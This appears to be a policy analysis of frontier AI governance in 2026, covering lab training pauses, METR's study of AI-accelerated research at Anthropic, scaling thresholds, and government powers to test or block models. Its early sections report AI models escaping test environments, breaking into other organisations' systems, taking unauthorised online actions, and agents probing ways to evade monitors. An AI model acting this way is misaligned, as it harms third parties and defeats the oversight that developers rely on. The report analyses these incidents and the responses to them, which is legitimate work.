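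The incident also prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests, through a test environment that should not have been connected to the internet. A few days later, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in one of the institute's tests.

In response, Anthropic paused outside organisations' cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own, until it had added monitoring that could block an escape as it happened. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August most of that training had resumed, but some environments were still on hold until a person reviewed them or a better classifier was ready.

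*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the pause in testing relatively minor and the pause in training plausibly a lot more expensive. This seems right, because stopping a test delays a model only if the developer needs the result before going further, while stopping reinforcement learning interrupts the work that makes the model more capable. Stopping a test also means the company learns less about what it has built. The essay also judges that Anthropic's training pause was smaller than OpenAI's, though Anthropic has not said what share of its training the pause covered.

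Anthropic's pre-release tests had missed the problem. The company acknowledged in a later assessment of the incidents that its audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It then added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking challenge with no legitimate solution, but the incidents had already damaged someone else's systems.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time the company paused training and internal use of its most capable models. The pause ended after 11 days, on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). For three weeks, outsiders who relied on OpenAI's announcements could not have known that training had resumed.

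OpenAI used the pause to have teams of its own agents attack its defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found weaknesses that let them escape isolation, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses and had found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet while staying hidden from its monitors.

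This is good evidence that the pause made the systems safer, but weaker evidence that it lasted long enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and the research group Redwood had found a flaw that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes when they reported their findings on 22 October.

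An incident didn't automatically cause a pause, because the decision still lay with each company's managers. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed in September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*, that Gemini had broken into three companies during a security test in May. Meta had disclosed a similar break-in by its Muse model in August. No training pause like OpenAI's was reported alongside either disclosure.

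### The model OpenAI shelved

The halt of GPT-6.1 Astra's release was closer to a model failing a gate than the September pause was, because OpenAI had evidence from testing and acted on it before the public could use the model. OpenAI halted the planned release on 28 September over safety concerns from its own researchers, and said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported worse results in safety tests.

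It is less clear that a written rule required this decision. OpenAI's High and Critical levels are defined by a model's capabilities, but the reported problem was that GPT-6.1 Astra acted without permission. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model, and a tendency to exceed its authority could mean that those safeguards are inadequate. But OpenAI could have made the same decision simply because it did not want to sell an unreliable product.

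OpenAI held back only the strongest model in the range. In late October it released GPT-6.1 Terra (Willison, 2026). Willison quotes an OpenAI employee who said that the company's models run from Luna through Terra and Sol up to Astra, and that models with the same version number may share training data. Customers could therefore get some of the new generation's benefits from Terra.

### Anthropic's delays in November

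On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of training. Unlike the summer pauses, this delay did not follow an incident, according to Amodei. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. Anthropic also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and reported that it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

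Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic postponed the general release of advanced models because they had not met the standards it thought more capable models needed. Besides the 14-day wait on using new models for research, Anthropic limited its own staff's use of one model while testing continued. Smaller research projects went on, so it could still test ideas for the next model while it waited.

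The postponed releases resemble the Mythos case, since finished models are waiting for safeguards. The later start to training is more unusual, because Anthropic had no test result to compare with a threshold and version 3 of its policy did not oblige it to wait. Anthropic based the decision on a forecast of the model's capabilities and of how attractive its weights would be to thieves. This let it act earlier than if it had waited for a test result, but outsiders cannot say what result would justify starting in January.

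### Were the pauses expensive?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have been held back. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, and Scripps News quotes him on "costly delays" in getting models to staff and customers. He calls a six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A delay of that length would halve a three-month lead if rivals kept working.

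The length of OpenAI's reinforcement learning pauses supports its complaint. They lasted 14 and 11 days, together about a third of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. The two pauses covered somewhat different sets of models, so any one model lost at most 25 days of training to them. The separate hold on the largest run lasted longer.

Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic gave up little by delaying in November. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the real one. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the products that would bring in money that quarter were already on sale. The share price rose by about 7 percent on the day the delay became news. Tech Trenches acknowledges that the rise is weak evidence, because an index provider was adding the stock that day and funds that track the index had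 to buy it.

Anthropic had also disclosed the delay earlier, in its prospectus filed on 26 October. It told investors that it had recently chosen to postpone training a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights. The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay is real, because a company that misleads investors there risks legal trouble. Tech Trenches treats the earlier disclosure as a sign that Anthropic was presenting an old decision as new leadership, but accepts that something changed. The filing listed slower progress relative to competitors among the risks, so Anthropic was at least willing to tell investors that safety work could cost them money.

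Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice in ways outsiders cannot easily see. OpenAI's pause after the break-ins may be an example of a forced decision. Its agents had attacked another company, and it could hardly have kept training in the same environment, so the pause was not entirely a voluntary sacrifice.

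On the available evidence, the pauses set back particular models and burdened the staff who had to rebuild the systems around them, but affected the companies as a whole much less. OpenAI could move most of the affected chips to other work, and Anthropic kept selling its existing models throughout the autumn. The hardest loss to make up is probably time on the strongest model, which both companies describe but neither has measured publicly.

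### What rivals did in the meantime

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was offline, another developer announced a new generation of models but, at the government's request, initially limited them to a small group of partners. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped training. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Cyber in the weeks before Anthropic announced its delays.

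Google moved fastest in the autumn. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on a coding index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Customers therefore had a strong new alternative while Anthropic postponed its releases, and the frontier as a whole would have slowed only if Google had waited too.

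August was the closest the leading companies came to slowing down together. Anthropic had paused some of its reinforcement learning while OpenAI was holding back its largest run. The break-ins seem to explain this more directly than the open letter that some people in the industry credited, because each company stopped the kind of work that had gone wrong and restarted it on its own schedule. In the letter, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the pauses as a first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

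## Has the threshold for AI speeding up its own development been crossed?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the AI R&D threshold in its scaling policy, which covers models that automate or greatly speed up AI research. A day earlier, it had written that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met that threshold. The two statements are compatible because the one to shareholders concerned the company's rate of progress, while the earlier one concerned a single model.

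AI's effect on research speed is harder to judge than a model's knowledge of biology, which a developer can test against a pass mark. Research speed also depends on staff, chips and ideas, so to work out AI's contribution, someone has to estimate how fast the company would have moved without it, which nobody can observe. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic warned that rapid automated research could upset the balance of power within and between countries even if people stayed in control, and could end in catastrophe if AI systems had dangerous goals of their own. Faster research also leaves less time to prepare every other safeguard.

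### What counts as a doubling

In March 2025 Anthropic split its original threshold into two. A model would cross the first if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the second if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. Crossing the first required Anthropic to identify the main ways a model with misaligned goals might cause harm and explain what it had done about them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first threshold, but it still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

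Version 3.0 of the policy, released two weeks later, set out a test of whether AI could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities grow or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of capability growth.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the policy as it stood in November. A company can now meet the threshold with a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, a far higher bar than entry-level work. It can also meet it through a doubling in the pace of progress, under these conditions:

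- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would see in two at the baseline pace.
- It compares the new pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- Automated research or engineering plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or chips.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

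Under this wording, AI does not have to double the pace by itself. The baseline has also changed from a fixed period, 2018–2024, to an estimate of progress without AI's contribution. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's August Risk Report described the test as a doubling "beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". This describes the danger better, because a comparison with 2018–2024 would count some acceleration that had nothing to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. However, outsiders can hardly estimate the new baseline themselves.

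### A survey, then a lost benchmark

Anthropic based its February rating of the risk from automated research partly on a small survey of its own staff. Its Risk Report found that Opus 4.6 could do long software engineering tasks to a high standard but was far from automating everything that research requires.

METR reviewed that section of the report in May and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the rating. It objected to the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that people are poorly calibrated on such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More importantly, the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. A company that looks only for a model able to replace its researchers could miss a doubling of research speed that comes from researchers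 using AI as an assistant.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the work, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. METR had more information than the public because Anthropic gave it a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

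Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the rating for automated research "stays at" low, although the February report had rated it very low. By then, models had saturated Anthropic's best task-based tests, and the company was less confident that it remained below the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into Anthropic's products. The company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

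In May METR asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators, meaning signs of acceleration that appear before finished models do. In August Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". METR later saw the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. The public statement was accurate but did not show how close the figure was to the threshold.

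METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published that review on 5 November together with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined the company's data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving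 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores on one scale. Scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies, which could explain the gap.

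Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the estimate might be too high because the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because progress in the comparison period might have been unusually slow.

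The estimate of acceleration depends noticeably on a few models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. Without them, according to thezvi, the data could reflect a single jump when Anthropic built the Mythos models, with no other change in pace. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of about 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and the newer internal models raised this to 1.9. However, METR's researchers had not expected to find much acceleration, so confirmation bias is unlikely to explain their finding.

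Employees gave much larger figures in informal polls on the company's messaging system. Users of its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, roughly twice what employees had claimed for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers.

Even if the employees were right, a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company. Suppose that half of all research time goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for experiments that AI does not speed up. The same research would then take

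0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54

of the original time, and progress would be about 1.85 times as fast. This is why Anthropic's clarification in April mattered. Had the threshold concerned productivity, the polls would have put the company far beyond it.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October, mostly by assisting human researchers. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR also found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because it had changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information.

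The published study's greatest weakness is that readers can check so little of it. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions relied on it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would help others to accelerate too, but conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

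His argument about helping competitors is plausible, since an account of what made research faster would help anyone trying to do the same. It would be a weaker reason to withhold the material from a regulator, who could read it in confidence. thezvi endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the material.

### How the baseline decides the verdict

Progress at 1.9 times the old rate looks like a near miss for a threshold of two, but the number means little until someone decides what to compare it with. Let *T* be the total acceleration, and *N* the acceleration that would have happened anyway because of better ideas, more staff and other causes. If the effects multiply, AI's own contribution is

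*A* = *T*/*N*.

Dividing the total acceleration factor of 1.9 by the factor of 1.2 from other causes leaves a factor of about 1.6 for AI. METR's guess that AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration gives about 1.7.

Whether 1.6 is enough depends on the threshold's wording. If AI must double the pace by itself, 1.6 clearly falls short. If the total must double and AI must explain a substantial part of that, AI's share is large enough, but the total of 1.9 is slightly below two, a gap that may be within the uncertainty.

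The right baseline is also uncertain. Anthropic compares its pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI. If other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times its old level, Anthropic would have to reach twice that, or 2.4 times the old level, to cross the threshold. In August the company was fairly confident that its acceleration in 2025 had come from causes other than AI, which supports a higher baseline. But if AI was already helping researchers during the period METR used for comparison, the baseline should be lower.

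The table applies four baselines to the same measurement. All the adjustments are illustrative.

| Baseline | Calculation | Pace relative to baseline | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9/1 | 1.9 | Just short |
| The same, with other causes adding 20 percent | 1.9/1.2 | 1.6 | No |
| The same, after removing a 10 percent boost that AI had already given | 1.9 × 1.1 | 2.1 | Yes |
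| The 2018–2024 pace, if progress had since become 1.5 times as fast | 1.9 × 1.5 | 2.9 | Yes |

Small adjustments, which nobody can measure precisely, are enough to change the answer. Even without them the answer would be uncertain, because METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to either side of two. Dividing by 1.2 gives an interval of about 1.25 to 2.3, which still includes a doubling.

Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that her colleagues' report and the wording of Anthropic's policy suggested that the threshold had already been crossed. The evidence on observed progress alone does not establish this. Her reading is easier to defend if expected progress also counts, because METR found that AI was already causing most of the acceleration and saw nothing that would clearly stop the acceleration from continuing.

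### What Anthropic decided in November

Anthropic's position changed over three versions of its share prospectus. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had occurred in the past, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

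Anthropic had published the system card for Mythos 5.2 the day before that last filing. In it, the company judged that the model had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. This is weak evidence about the second way of meeting the threshold, which concerns the pace across successive models, including ones not yet released.

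Anthropic had good reason to use a forecast. Benchmark scores lag behind the research, because a model can be tested only after the research that produced it is done. A company that waits for a year of scores to confirm a doubling could already be well into the next one. Safety buffers also exist because of this delay.

But outsiders cannot judge the forecast, because Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. It redacted material from METR's study, including its forecasts for future models. The lack of detail is less suspicious here than it might be, because Anthropic reached the conclusion that was less convenient for it, nine days before its shares began trading. It would matter far more if Anthropic used an unpublished forecast to decide that it was still below a threshold.

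### What the threshold switched on

On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The determination dated from 10 November. In the filing that day, Anthropic had said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

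The policy does set out what the company plans to do at this threshold, as Zinner describes:

- Record all critical AI development activity, and use AI to search the records for security threats and troubling behaviour by employees or by AI systems. Anthropic calls this an "eyes on everything" state.
- Pursue ambitious research on security.
- Assess its models' alignment systematically, by examining their internal workings and by trying to provoke bad behaviour.
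- Become better at finding jailbreaks in its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes (which pay outsiders to find flaws) put together.
- Describe its progress in Risk Reports, subject to outside review.

The record-keeping addresses Anthropic's warning to investors that it might lose sight of processes which no group of people could then understand or control. If AI writes most of the code and researchers approve changes faster than they can study them, a complete record at least lets someone investigate later. But the record-keeping also relies on AI to search for misconduct by AI, so a weakness that the models share could hide that misconduct.

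None of these plans requires Anthropic to slow down. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* says the company must consider new protections, and cites a letter in which its founders told investors that safe development might require a slower pace but did not promise one. In February, thezvi called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and the November determination fits that description well.

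Anthropic's remaining duty to delay could still apply, but it depends on the company having a clear lead over competitors. A determination based on future models makes it easier to say that Anthropic will soon have a model capable enough to trigger that duty, but clear evidence of a lead is unlikely while the top American developers are so close together. The delays Anthropic announced on 30 November, including the short wait before new models are allowed to help with research, therefore look voluntary rather than required by crossing the threshold.

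Critics wanted a much stronger response. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, condemned Anthropic for pursuing recursive self-improvement in a statement whose signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while privately telling potential investors that self-improvement was its competitive advantage. HeadTopics' *Anthropic impulsa IA autoevolutiva ante alertas de riesgos catastróficos* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 and considers it extraordinarily urgent to stop or substantially slow frontier development.

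METR's evidence does not show that Anthropic had a system that could improve itself without people. Anthropic's researchers still directed the work, and according to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. But a threshold that required full autonomy would give no warning of the stage before it, when people still have time to change the safeguards.

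### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a much higher threshold for pace. It rates a model High for self-improvement if the model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. A model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generational improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

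An acceleration of 1.9 times would be far short of that fivefold standard, though the help that Anthropic's staff describe might well meet OpenAI's High level. OpenAI would act later than Anthropic, but a Critical rating would require it to halt development, while Anthropic's threshold leads to monitoring, research and reporting.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has one level for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and another for models that can fully automate, at comparable cost, the work of any Google team improving AI. The first level has no numerical threshold, so a near doubling of the rate of progress would probably qualify if Google DeepMind measured one. Google DeepMind reviews large-scale internal use of models at these levels, which is sensible because a model can speed up research without ever being sold.

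OpenAI is trying to automate research and, according to The Indian Express, described itself as "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call in September for slower frontier development. METR's study covered only Anthropic, so it provides no evidence of how close either company was to its own threshold.

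## Which governments can test or block a frontier model?

METR could examine Anthropic's research because Anthropic invited it to, and Anthropic then decided which evidence the public would see. A government with the right law can act without the developer's invitation. Such a law can let it require notice of a model, test the model, require a safety plan from its developer, or stop a release or training run. A government may have some of these powers without the others. From 2023 to early 2025, the US government had a right to be told about the largest training runs but no right to halt them. China's regulators can keep a chatbot off the market, but their checks have little to do with pathogens or cyberattacks.

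| | To be told | To test | To require a safety plan | To stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States, federal** | No reporting duty since January 2025 | By agreement | No | No general power; used export controls once |
| **California** | Serious incidents; risks from internal use | No | Yes | No |
| **New York, from January 2027** | Serious incidents | No | Yes | No |
| **European Union** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sale and supply in the EU |
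| **United Kingdom** | By agreement | By agreement | No | No |
| **China** | Filing before public release | Reviews the provider's own tests | Mainly for content | Public release in China |

None of these governments has a law written to stop a training run, but China's government could probably stop one at a Chinese company anyway.

### The American reporting duty and its repeal

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA (Federal Register, 2023). Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about current or planned training, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests on dangers such as biological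 weapons and self-replication.

Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Running at 40 percent of its peak speed, a cluster at this threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

The order gave the department no power to act on what it learned. Its strength was that the duty applied as soon as a company intended to build such a model, so it covered training and internal use as well as release. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Probably no released model had passed 10²⁶ operations by then, so the government lost this source of information just before it would have become useful. On 23 January Trump signed another order, which told officials to plan for American dominance in AI, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*.

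### Testing by agreement

US government testing of AI models continued after the change of president. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it has renegotiated the older agreements to fit the new administration's policy, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

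*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and CAISI can also test in classified settings with staff from other agencies. CAISI gets better access than most outside researchers, but a developer that dislikes the results can still release the model.

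After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the White House created a separate review, set out in Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends classified networks, runs a secret benchmark of hacking ability. If a model scores high enough, the agency's director may designate it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

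The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help design a pathogen would not qualify. The developer can also keep using the model internally and training its successor during the 30 days.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft of the order would have made the review mandatory. A later draft allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). According to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry figures.

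### How voluntary is the review?

Section 3(c) of the June order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5. This requirement is compatible with section 3(c), which limits only what officials may do under that section, because the department used export-control law instead.

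Export law is an awkward tool for stopping a dangerous model. If Anthropic had been able to check its customers' nationality, it might have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans, including criminals. Export law also covers a developer's foreign employees, so it could seriously disrupt the developer's research.

Any company that watched this happen has a reason to cooperate when officials ask. Another developer did so later in June by limiting access to its new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had already described the June order as "voluntary in form" but noted how much it set up, including the classified benchmarks and the review window before release.

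Outsiders can't judge how much pressure the review puts on developers, because the government has kept the details secret. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

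Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the arrangement de facto licensing. That fairly describes the risk, but there is no public case of the government using the framework to refuse a release, though a refusal might never become public. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a question that matters a great deal to Britain.

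### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Under the accord, each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

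This agreement does not require the companies to tell the government about a model, let it run a test or wait for its approval. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an auditor and agree on the scope. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism and quotes Trump calling the pact "morally binding".

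The administration has since added dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and to "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. These deadlines make the promises easier to check, but they probably change less at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already work with outside evaluators, than at companies with less experience of outside review.

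Two other federal efforts rely on existing law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and the law firm Baker Botts expects the agency to compel documents and testimony from executives. This power gives the government a right to information from the companies, though mostly after something has gone wrong. In principle, the FTC could also treat a company's broken safety promise as deception.

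Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due at the start of February.

### Safety plans under state law

In the United States, the laws that require AI companies to publish a safety plan are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and send it summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models. Each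 violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

SB 53 lets companies decide most of what goes into their frameworks, so the state can fine a developer for breaking its commitments but not for making weak ones. The law also doesn't let the state block a model. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden companies to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

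New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It otherwise closely follows California's law. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) said California's rules were effectively about to become law in New York too. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws as a transparency measure that Anthropic supported.

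The original 2025 text of another California bill, SB 813, proposed that the state authorise private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. This would reward safety work without letting the state block a model, but its value would depend on the certifiers, who might compete for customers by being lenient.

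### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override, or preempt, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against broad preemption of state AI laws, and a later attempt to add preemption to a defence bill also failed.

Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single "minimally burdensome" standard. In July the FTC sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules already override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied that the FTC has no authority to do this.

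None of these steps was a statute, and none had removed the frontier AI laws in California or New York by the end of November. But they may have influenced Colorado, which replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department.

In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June that would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Their narrower FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the main areas the state frontier laws cover. Trahan's office said the bill would turn the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal ones (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee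 this Summer*).

The bill's prospects changed when Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. Trahan is rewriting it so that it overrides only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Under Trahan's version, states could still set stricter rules than the federal government, but someone would have to decide which law is stronger when the two are designed differently.

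### The European Union can act after release

The European Union has the broadest legal powers of the governments here. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 100-day run on 10,000 H100s would exceed that threshold but not 10²⁶. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

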